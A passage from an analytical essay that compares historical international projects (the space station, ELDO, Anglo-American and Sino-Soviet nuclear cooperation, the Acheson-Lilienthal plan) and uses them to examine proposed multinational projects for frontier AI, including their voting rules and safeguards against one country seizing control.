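
Both countries are preparing for separate stations. Roscosmos plans to launch the first module of its station in 2028. NASA has asked American companies to propose commercial stations by 8 December 2026 and says it expects to award contracts in spring 2027. As retirement approaches, a partner that leaves gives up fewer years of use. In the calculation above, a station worth 8 a year is worth 32 over its last four years but only 8 in its last. Partners therefore have the least leverage over each other near the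 end, when they still have to bring down a very large object together.

### Too little dependence, and too little coordination

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit for about two days. Engineers had to agree on a docking mechanism and, because the two cabins used different air, build a connecting module. Otherwise each country used its own rocket, spacecraft and mission control, and each crew could go home without the other's help. The partners could therefore keep most of their technology secret.

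For the same reason, Apollo-Soyuz created little that either government would miss. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington cut back cooperation, and no American spacecraft docked with a Russian one again until 1995. The mission was meant as a single demonstration, so it did not fail. But the ties it created were too weak to keep the two governments working together through a crisis, whereas the station's ties did so in 2022.

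The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which European governments and Australia created in the early 1960s, divided the work on its Europa rocket among its members. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy provided the test satellite, and Australia the original launch site. No country could launch the rocket alone, but the partners also failed to reach orbit together. The British stage performed well, but faults in the upper stages, the nose covering and the guidance system caused every attempt to fail. Britain withdrew, and the remaining members cancelled the programme in 1973.

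Splitting the work on a rocket between countries is hard because one fault can destroy the whole flight. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of working, the rocket succeeds about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If engineers in different countries must also get the two connections between the stages right, and each connection has the same 80% chance of working, the rocket succeeds only a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

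ELDO had no central manager strong enough to make national teams change their designs. Its successor, ESA, gave France the lead on the Ariane rocket, which reached orbit on its first flight in 1979. The change in management does not fully explain that success, because France also paid most of the bill and the engineers had learned from earlier failures. The space station's partners similarly put the United States in charge of integration. The drawback is that the partner that fits the parts together learns the most about the whole and would have the easiest time carrying on alone.

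### The country outside

China was interested in joining the station, but since 2011 an American law, the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China without specific permission. The law's supporters were concerned about espionage and human rights. Even without that law, China would have needed broad support from the partners to join, because the 1998 agreement lets an outsider use a partner's laboratory only if all the partners consent.

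China began launching the modules of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed it in 2022. Beijing had planned a station since 1992, so its exclusion from the International Space Station did not create the programme. Exclusion may have made the programme more urgent, and it meant that China learned to do every job itself. China now needs nothing from the International Space Station, so the partners in that station cannot influence Beijing by threatening to withhold anything.

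Keeping China out protected some American technology, though it is hard to tell how much China would have learned as a partner. The station agreement allowed partners to keep detailed designs to themselves, so China could have joined without getting full access.

The rivalry now affects the station's future. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2026), a statement on the Senate bill, the committee's chairman says the bill would require two commercial stations in orbit before the old one retires and would protect NASA's secrets from Chinese spies. He presents it as a way to make sure that America, rather than China, leads in space. If NASA retired the station before a replacement was ready, China could have the only large laboratory in orbit.

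### What a laboratory can show about decisive power

The station is good evidence that hostile governments can keep operating something together when each needs the other every month. It is much weaker evidence that they would resist the temptation to seize a dangerous technology, because a government that took over the station would gain no military power.

Suppose sharing a capability is worth 10 to each partner, and a partner that leaves gets value in proportion to how much of the capability it can keep working alone. If sole control is also worth about 10, as it might be for a laboratory, a partner has to keep nearly all of the capability working before leaving makes sense. If sole control is worth 100, the partner does better alone once it can keep more than a tenth of it working. To prevent that, the work would have to be divided so that no partner could keep more than a tenth of the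 capability working alone, and the partners would have to avoid learning each other's parts for as long as the project lasted.

The station also depends on its partners for as long as it operates, because it is useful only while fuel, crews and spare parts keep arriving. A bomb or a store of enriched uranium remains dangerous even after a partner that helped make it leaves. British scientists were useful to the American bomb project during the war, but that gave Britain little protection in 1946, when the United States already had the weapon.

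## What happens when a partner is shut out or seizes the project

Britain was the first country to begin a concerted atomic bomb programme. During the war it paused that work and moved its experts into the American project as a junior partner, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe. What Britain gained from the project after the war depended on American promises, most of which the United States had stopped keeping within a year of the war's end.

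### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

The two leaders signed their main agreement in August 1943. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they settled five things:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to anyone else unless both agreed.
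- The American president would decide what share Britain got of any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

The committee's members and their immediate advisers would exchange all information. Scientists working on the same part of the research would also share their information fully. But for the design, construction and operation of large plants, the partners would share only what the committee approved case by case. They had decided not to build these plants in both countries, so the plants were in the United States. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to information about large plants, which was the knowledge it would most need if it had to work alone.

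The agreement had no expiry date, no rules for leaving and no penalties. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill added a short paper extending full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, beyond the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Under its terms, the United States needed British consent to stop cooperating. But Roosevelt died the following April, and the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of it, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

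### How a law overrode the promise

In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada again promised "full and effective cooperation" and asked the Combined Policy Committee to work out the details. Arneson's State Department history, *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how the committee failed.

One obstacle to a new atomic agreement was keeping it secret. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, and the committee's American members feared that publishing the agreement would damage the UN talks on international control. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the new terms only in the committee's minutes. The Americans replied that this would still change the basis of the Quebec Agreement and so would have to be reported.

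The other obstacle was a disagreement about what to share. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. American officials did not want to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in another war. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to information that would speed up its new programme. Truman answered that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

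U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) then banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying fissile material to any foreign government. Later treaties approved by the Senate and later agreements approved by Congress would override the act, but the Quebec Agreement was neither. Nobody faced a penalty for breaking the promise to Britain, but an American who gave Britain secret plant designs to help it could now be imprisoned for up to twenty years.

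Attlee explained in a letter to Churchill, catalogued by the University of Cambridge, that the Americans later wanted to drop the British right of consent because Congress had never been informed of it and because it exceeded a president's authority.

Churchill believed that Congress passed the act because it did not know about the Quebec Agreement, according to University of Toronto's *December 1953-January 1954*. He told Parliament that he had shown the agreement to the act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, in January 1952, and that McMahon said Congress would not have passed the act if it had known (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 April 1954 vol 526 cc1139-41*, 1954). This is not strong evidence, because McMahon had died in July 1952 and could not confirm the account, and Churchill was trying to get the restrictions lifted.

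The dates also count against Churchill's explanation. Truman knew about the agreement and had refused to share plant designs in the spring of 1946, months before he signed the act. If Congress had known about the agreement, it might have made an exception for Britain, but the president would still have had to be willing to use it. The act mainly meant that a later president could no longer reverse the refusal without Congress.

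Secrecy left the promise with no one to defend it, which made it easy to break. Roosevelt could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty about a bomb whose existence he was hiding, and Britain could not appeal to the American public. As late as March 1951, Truman refused Churchill's request to publish the agreement, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 22 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

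### What Britain had left to bargain with

Britain still had uranium ore. An interim deal of July 1946 split new supplies equally between the two countries, although Britain had no plants ready to use its half. By late 1947 ore was piling up in Britain while the American programme was running short. Arneson lists the British stockpile and a larger share of the ore from the Belgian Congo among the things the United States wanted from new talks. Leading members of Congress had also learned that year about the British right of consent and wanted to end it.

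The new arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have most of the ore. In return, the American president no longer had control over Britain's industrial use of atomic energy, and Britain was promised exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. The 1946 act kept these exchanges narrower than Britain wanted.

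Britain may have given up little by surrendering the right of consent. In July 1945 it had agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and it could not physically stop an American bomber. Churchill thought the right more valuable. In Hansard's *HC Deb 08 April 1954 vol 526 cc528-30* (1954), he says he would have applied it to the hydrogen bomb too if the agreement had stayed in force. Losing the ore mattered more in practice, because it was the one thing the United States needed from Britain.

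Britain had decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who led the work, and several of his colleagues had been at Los Alamos during the war. They tested a bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952.

The United States loosened its ban on sharing nuclear information as Britain's weapons program advanced. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) let the United States share some restricted data with other nations, and Congress widened the exception in 1954. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, the same year the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1958 Congress let the government share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain, and the two governments signed a new agreement that July. The general ban remains in American law, with exceptions (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2161*).

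So Britain regained access after it had shown that it could build the bomb without American help. By then, the exclusion deprived the United States of British cooperation without keeping the bomb from Britain.

### The bomb that stayed in a railway car

Nikita Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology with China because doing so might weaken Soviet military superiority within the communist bloc, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that he changed his mind because he needed Mao Zedong's support against rivals in Moscow. Khrushchev began with help for peaceful research in 1954. With Mao's backing, he survived an attempt to remove him in June 1957, and he then offered help with weapons as well.

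In an October 1957 accord, the Soviet Union agreed to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints, and to sell it equipment for enriching uranium. It also agreed to help with missiles and a test site. But Moscow allowed the specialists who lectured on the bomb to discuss only a 1951 design, and only the parts they had worked on themselves. It also withheld the technology for the porous barriers central to the enrichment process.

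Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled an island held by Taiwan. China had not consulted Moscow, which then felt obliged to offer it nuclear protection. During the fighting, an American-made Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. The Soviet Union asked for it, but China took months to hand it over, and the heat sensor was missing. Khrushchev began to regret the accord.

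Soviet officials first delayed sending China the model bomb by complaining about the storeroom China had built for it. By one Russian account, the bomb sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, pending an order to ship it. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it was suspending delivery because news of the transfer could wreck its talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. It suggested revisiting the question in two years and argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, since China would need at least that long to produce fissile material.

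Because other military aid continued, Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant this as a warning. But after the leaders quarrelled that October, Soviet officials began delaying or refusing Chinese requests. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

The Soviets left behind a half-built industry. Of 30 planned nuclear projects, China had completed nine, and it had to shut down another nine because it lacked Soviet equipment and materials. But it had thousands of newly trained people. The staff of its main nuclear physics institute had grown from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 people in two and a half years. Chinese leaders planned to build a bomb within eight years and named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. They tested the bomb in October 1964, nearly three years ahead of schedule.

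Historians disagree about how much the earlier aid helped. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years and argues that the aid hindered the program in the longer run. The history of the Lanzhou enrichment plant supports Shen and Xia's conclusion. Soviet specialists were still installing its equipment when they left, and it later produced the uranium for the first Chinese bomb. The 15-year claim looks like boasting, since Chinese engineers had to solve many of the hardest problems themselves.

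If Khrushchev wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, the model bomb was the wrong thing to withhold. Lanzhou didn't produce its first weapons-grade uranium until January 1964, more than four years after the letter about the model bomb. China could work on a design in the meantime, but it could not have used even a perfect blueprint without the uranium. Aleksei Brezhnev, an official at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision on the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage.

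### What exclusion achieved

| | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Why the leader shared | Wartime need for scientists and speed | Khrushchev's need for Mao's support |
| Break | Act of August 1946 | Letter of June 1959; specialists gone by August 1960 |
| What the excluded partner kept | Experienced scientists and a claim on uranium ore | Trained staff, finished projects and a part-built enrichment plant |
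| From the break to the first test | Six years and two months | Five years and four months |
| Later relations with the leader | Renewed exchange from 1958 | Open rivalry |

In both cases the leading partner shared because of a temporary need and stopped when the need passed. The excluded partner then used what it had learned to build a bomb alone. Exclusion probably slowed both programmes, since Britain had to rediscover how to build large plants and China had expected to finish its main projects by 1960. It also gave each government another reason to want a bomb that no ally could withhold.

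Two cases are not enough to show that exclusion always fails. Britain and China were large states with capable scientists and governments willing to pay, and a smaller partner might have given up. The outcome also depends on what the partner has already learned. Iran, for example, had learned nothing from its share in Eurodif that it could use to build a plant alone.

A leader that wants to be able to exclude a partner later therefore has a reason to teach it little from the start. The partner should insist on learning early, because the leader can take back anything it contributes except knowledge.

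### The remedy for seizure

Britain had no comparable plant of its own to fall back on in 1946, because all the large ones were in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of that year proposed a way to prevent any country from being caught in that position. The Atomic Development Authority's charter would set out how the Authority should spread plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance". This would also protect countries if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

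*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would allocate the dangerous plants among countries on security grounds, even though the plants would also produce electricity that other countries might need more. Each host could choose where within its borders to put its plant. For the safer power reactors, the report suggests that countries could bid against each other, so that those with little coal or water power would pay the most.

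Guards could not hold a plant against the host's own army, so the consultants added other protections. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as was economically sensible, denature material or keep it at low concentrations where it could, and design the plants to be as little use to a bomb-maker as possible. Seizing a plant would then bring no immediate military advantage, but it would unmistakably alert other countries, giving them the year or more of warning that the consultants counted on.

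This works only if

*D* + *R* < *W*

where *W* is the warning time, *D* is the time other states take to notice the violation and agree on what has happened, and *R* is the time they take to respond effectively. An open seizure makes *D* short, because the host has to expel or arrest the foreign staff. *R* includes political delay as well as military preparation, which is why Baruch worried so much about a veto in the Security Council.

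### One host or four

The following two cases use made-up numbers and differ only in where the plants are. In both, the warning time is the same, and other governments take one week to confirm that a host has seized its plants.

In the first case, one host holds everything. The others could build new plants, but that would take years, so their only useful response is force. They need 13 weeks to assemble their forces, which brings the total to 14 weeks.

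In the second case, four hosts each hold a quarter of the plants, and one seizes its share. The other three can respond by taking over the plants on their own territory. They need two weeks to decide and act, which puts them three weeks behind the first host in total. From then on, each produces bomb material as fast as the first host.

| Warning time | One host holds everything | Four hosts hold a quarter each | Output of each other host when the warning time ends, as a share of the seizing host's |
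|---|---|---|---|
| One year (52 weeks) | 38 weeks to spare | 49 weeks to spare | 94% |
| Three months (13 weeks) | 1 week too late | 10 weeks to spare | 77% |
| One month (4 weeks) | 10 weeks too late | 1 week to spare | 25% |
| One week | 13 weeks too late | 2 weeks too late | None |

(The last column applies only to the four-host case.)

With a year's warning, both arrangements meet the condition, but the one-host arrangement does so only if the other partners are ready to go to war. With three months' warning, the low end of Baruch's estimate, only the four-host arrangement meets it. With one week's warning, neither does, because the first host finishes before anyone else has started.

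In the one-month row, the three other hosts have responded in time, but each has made only a quarter as much material as the seizing host. If they pool their output, they overtake it after four and a half weeks, because three plants running for a week and a half produce as much as one running for four and a half weeks. They may not pool anything if they distrust each other or if one of them sides with the seizing host.

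Assuming equal warning times understates one benefit of spreading the plants among hosts. A host with a quarter of the capacity needs longer to make the same amount of material, up to four times as long if production is the only delay.

Large stocks of enriched uranium shorten the warning time. Suppose a host's plants would need a year to enrich enough natural uranium for a decisive number of bombs. By the separative-work figures given earlier, the same plants would need about 13 weeks if the host also seized enough reactor fuel enriched to 4%. They would need less than three weeks if they started with uranium at 20%, and about four days at 60%. These times don't include turning the uranium into weapons. A host could move from the top row of the table to below the bottom one without adding any machines, so the consultants' advice to keep stocks small and low-grade matters at least as much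 as their advice on location.

Spreading the plants also puts more governments in a position to seize one. If each of four hosts independently has a 2% chance of attempting a seizure over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). However, a host would gain less from seizing one of several plants, which should make each host less likely to try.

The balance also depends on who the hosts are. If three of the four hosts were American allies, the Soviet Union would have seen only a quarter of the plants as being on its own side. A country with no plant would have to trust one of the hosts.

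The consultants' plan could keep a cheat from winning an arms race, but it could not prevent the race or save the joint project. The other hosts would respond to a seizure by seizing their own plants, which would leave several national bomb programmes in place of one Authority.

### The right to leave and the means to leave

A withdrawal clause sets out when a partner may leave and how much notice it must give. The British and Chinese cases suggest that such clauses have little effect on a government that has decided to leave. The United States had promised not to end cooperation without British agreement, a stricter commitment than almost any withdrawal clause, but it ended most of the cooperation anyway. British officials eventually adopted a more convenient reading of the promise. MacArthur's *Memorandum of Conversation*, written for the State Department, records the personal view of Roger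 Makins, the British ambassador in Washington, in 1953 that wartime agreements had obviously been meant to last only as long as the war.

Notice periods are useful when a partner still wants to look law-abiding. Russia threatened to leave the space station but never gave the required year's notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, claiming that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it still had a reactor and thousands of used fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

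Penalties have a similar weakness, because they work only if the other partners can still impose them after the break. Suppose a partner would gain 100 by seizing a project. It would immediately lose a deposit of 5, and would lose another 200 if the others managed to penalize it. If it expects a 90% chance of that, its expected loss is 185, which is more than it would gain. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is only 45, and the partner comes out ahead by seizing the project. The chance may be lower still once the warning time has run out and the partner has a decisive weapon, so a severe but delayed penalty can deter less than a modest one that takes effect immediately.

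The most effective penalty in the British case was Britain's hold on ore that the United States needed, though no agreement had provided for it. The ore was unused and already in Britain, so the United States returned to negotiations in 1947. After Britain gave up most of the ore, American officials had less reason to offer anything more.

The other partners' warning time depends on what a departing partner can take with it. In the enrichment example, a partner that keeps its plants needs days if it also has a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and a year if it has only natural uranium. Britain and China, which had trained people but lacked a complete set of working plants when they left, needed more than five years.

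A treaty can try to move a departing partner down this scale by requiring it to send its stocks abroad before its withdrawal takes effect. But a government that is about to seize a plant is unlikely to ship out the uranium first, so the stocks have to be small or already abroad before the dispute begins.

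## Proposals for a joint project to build advanced AI

By early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted joint ownership of frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day. The detailed designs come from researchers, who disagree about what states should share.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, set out a joint project led by the United States, which he called Intelsat for AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead let investors around the world buy shares in AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which governments would make AI research public and dozens of companies would advance together.

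| Proposal | What states would share | Who could join | Who would decide | Projects outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One laboratory's results | Any state | Not specified | Illegal above a compute limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | Ownership, votes, data centres, encrypted weights | Nine founders, then other states and large companies | The United States on most matters | Need permission above a compute limit |
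| Open global investment | Shares in AI companies | Investors from almost anywhere | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Allowed in some versions |
| Plan A | Research | The United States, China and others | Separate companies, within limits that governments enforce | Secret projects would break the deal |

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a moratorium

MAGIC's members would forbid anyone else to train a model using more than a set amount of computing. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans. Hausenloy and colleagues thought it too risky to inspect systems only after training, because a model's abilities might grow quickly during training. Like the consultants of 1946, they wanted to ban the dangerous activity itself for everyone outside one international body.

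Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. Later they would track advanced chips through a register. They would also withhold chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run, and accepted that members would have to lower it as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, the limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² after five years (10²⁴ ÷ 32). Each cut would bring more ordinary computing under the ban and make a banned training run easier to hide.

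The laboratory would start with models about as capable as existing ones and would build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its sensitive systems would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for leaking secrets, and promise not to join similar projects afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested locating it in a neutral country like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

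Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead the project with a few supporters, then admit any state that wanted to join. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more member. But few members could take part in the most advanced research, because a larger and more varied staff would be harder to vet. Most would be like Eurodif's foreign shareholders, who were entitled to enriched uranium but had no access to the enrichment technology.

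MAGIC's biggest gap is that it has no rule for making decisions. Someone would have to judge when a model was safe enough to release or to replace with a stronger one, and a state that controlled those judgements would control the project. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside political feasibility, though they suggested that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty.

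Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single site, mainly because centralised research might be slow and narrow. A network would also leave less for any one host country to seize, as with the dispersed plants proposed in 1946.

### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill calls his proposal a best guess, expects many of its details to be wrong, and does not currently plan to take the work further. He made it unusually specific so that others could criticise it.

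One proposal would give the project a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time. It is based on the view that AI may soon speed up AI research dramatically, and that a developer without close rivals could then pause for a few months to deal with a danger. The proposal is also meant to keep any one country from controlling the result. These aims are hard to reconcile, because it gives the United States a majority of the votes to make the project acceptable to Washington.

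The nine founders would be:

- the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor supply chain

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could also join later as an ordinary member, but the omission is awkward because the project would depend on chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder either, because he presumes the United States would refuse.

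Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only with its approval and under oversight to check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably respected the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would be shut out of AI-related trade.

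The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects this to bring AGI sooner, but accepts that in return for more control over when to stop. The project would therefore create some of the danger it was meant to manage, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done.

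According to MacAskill, the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Countries in good standing would receive their shares free. The table shows who would pay for the training run if everyone else contributed in proportion to their equity.

| Shareholder | Equity | Payment towards $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $578 billion |
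| Eight other founders together | 15% | $167 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Nothing |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | $256 billion |

Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill included both measures in case the United States tried to take over the data centres after creating AGI.

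The founders would negotiate permanent rules within five years of creating AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's founders made a similar promise, but once AGI existed, the United States might need its partners less than ever, just as the talks began.

### When two thirds of the votes is one country

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project in which most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. It presents this as the core of the plan, with other countries having a real say in only a few decisions, including the principles governing an AI's behaviour, its deployment and the release of its weights. In MacAskill's summary, these decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine.

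If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just above the 66.7% they needed, so they could outvote everyone else if they all agreed. If the eight smaller founders split their share equally, each would have 1.9%, and the United States would need support from outside the group if even one of them objected.

But companies that bought equity would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds alone. The countries in good standing may have no votes either, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case only the founders' equity would count, and the American share of votes would rise to 77.6%.

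| Equity that carries votes | Total | United States alone | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States, with 52% of the equity, would have two thirds of the votes by itself once 22% of the equity carried no vote (52 ÷ 78). The project might start out this way even if companies never bought any shares, because it would sell 23% of the equity in stages. Until it had sold some of that to other countries, the United States could have at least 67.5% of the votes.

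The other founders' only protection would then be the rule requiring six of the nine to agree, which lets any four block a major decision. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the "vote share". Under the draft, an American government with 67.5% could choose the company that builds AGI, release the weights and decide which countries are in good standing. It could also amend the treaty to remove any other protection.

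The opposite reading would make the project hard to run. If companies and countries in good standing could not vote but their equity still counted toward the total, only 67 of the 100 points could be cast. A major decision would need 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a point could veto it.

The draft also leaves out the kill switches and the split weights. These look like oversights in a work in progress, and a few sentences could correct them. But without these limits, the partners would help pay for a project that the United States could run as it liked. A final treaty would need to define which shares count and prevent the United States from amending the founders' rule on its own.

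Some small founders might also be left off the board, which would include only countries that provided more than 1% of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below that level. It would count as one of nine founders in a major decision but have no seat on the board that discussed it.

### How many leaders it takes

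In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain why they want several governments to share control of a project to build AGI. If AGI quickly led to much more capable AI, they argue, the project could automate the economy, disarm other countries and become a world government in practice. Its governing board would have the final say over how the AI behaved, so it would be important to keep any one person from controlling the board.

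A simple model illustrates the benefit of shared control. Suppose a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four such leaders would have to cooperate, the risk falls to 0.16% (0.2⁴).

The calculation does not fit Intelsat for AGI very well, because the United States could make most decisions alone. For those decisions, the risk in the model stays at 20%. The rule requiring six founders would lower the risk for major decisions to about 0.006%. Under the draft treaty, however, that risk could return to 20%, because the United States might have two thirds of the votes.

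Like the earlier figures for threshold rules, the model assumes that partners decide independently. A commenter on the note objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home, so the same movement could win power in several democracies.

MacAskill and Hadshar propose fixing each country's voting weight in advance. They reject one vote per person, because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. They also reject one vote per country, which would give people in small states far more influence than Americans. Fixed weights avoid a contest to grow fastest, but MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

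### Why the United States might agree

Allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill also thinks some of the best American researchers might be more willing to join a project with international checks and accept its strict security rules.

He lists threats that allies could make as well. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, supply China instead, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could also start a rival project, which he compares to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. He also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

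MacAskill acknowledges that most of these threats sound implausible today. He expects governments to behave differently if they believe that a rival is close to AGI and that they may soon lose all their power. He also thinks weak threats might be enough, since the US would give up little under his plan.

MacAskill's argument is strongest in a crisis. If American leaders see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, they may welcome help with the cost but have little reason to share control. If they expect AI to transform the balance of power within a year or two, they will take the risks and the threats more seriously. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely to start in the second situation, but he considers the first situation more probable overall. A crisis would also leave little time to negotiate, so he wants a good design ready beforehand.

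### The case for one country, private companies or the UN

MacAskill tentatively prefers his plan to the three alternatives he compares it with. His main doubts are that it is unusual, that it might become slow and bureaucratic, and that it might concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would.

| Alternative | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only project | Faster decisions, less bureaucracy, fewer people who could leak secrets | Less protection against an AI-enabled dictatorship; less legitimacy abroad; probably less sharing of benefits |
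| Private companies under regulation | Power less concentrated; more innovation | Companies may race each other; security may be weaker |
| A UN-led project | More legitimate; China more likely to join | Harder to agree; more concessions to authoritarian states; possible deadlock in the Security Council |

If speed is decisive, the case for a US-only project is stronger than it appears in the table. If a rival overtook a slow joint project, the project's members would have no lead and little influence over the rival. But allies might contribute enough money and chips to widen the lead.

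China also has much the same reason to fear a joint project that Washington can run alone as it has to fear a purely American one. MacAskill would try to reduce this fear by offering China membership, profits and promises about its sovereignty. China would first have to stop its own frontier AI work, or at least submit it for approval. The Soviet Union faced much the same demand under the Baruch Plan.

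The UN alternative would address that objection better if China and the United States had comparable power over it. But then each would probably want a veto, and the project might be unable to act. MacAskill and Hadshar are also reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over a project that could become a world government.

### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares

In 2025, Bostrom proposed open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, charities, pension funds and governments from around the world could buy shares in them. The companies would follow the safety rules of the country where they were based, presumably the United States. In return, that country's government would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

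This is at most a weak form of joint control. Governments could own shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, but would not run the project together. Bostrom sees that as an advantage, because investors, courts and companies already understand property rights, whereas a new international organisation would have to invent its rules under pressure. He also expects rich and powerful people who own shares to defend the arrangement. Since several AI companies already have foreign investors, governments could move in this direction immediately.

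He objects that a joint government project would need enormous public funding and could take years to set up. He also thinks a staff drawn from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make espionage hard to prevent. Other companies and countries could continue their own projects unless a binding agreement stopped them, and he thinks governments are unlikely to accept such an agreement at present.

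Bostrom also argues that a US-only project would be less fair than ownership through company shares, because it would exclude about 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042), compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for global ownership of company shares.

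The gap is small, and it measures wealth better than control because some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom suggests that some could carry 1,000 votes and others only one. If insiders owned 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and the public owned the rest in one-vote shares, the insiders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 ÷ 1,099). He would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely, but the basic model does not require it.

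Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country, as Iran did at Eurodif. The United States might keep its promise not to seize the company but still bar it from selling its best models abroad. Bostrom acknowledges that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects even if they owned many shares. He claims only that these rivals would have less reason to hurry than if an American government project excluded them completely.

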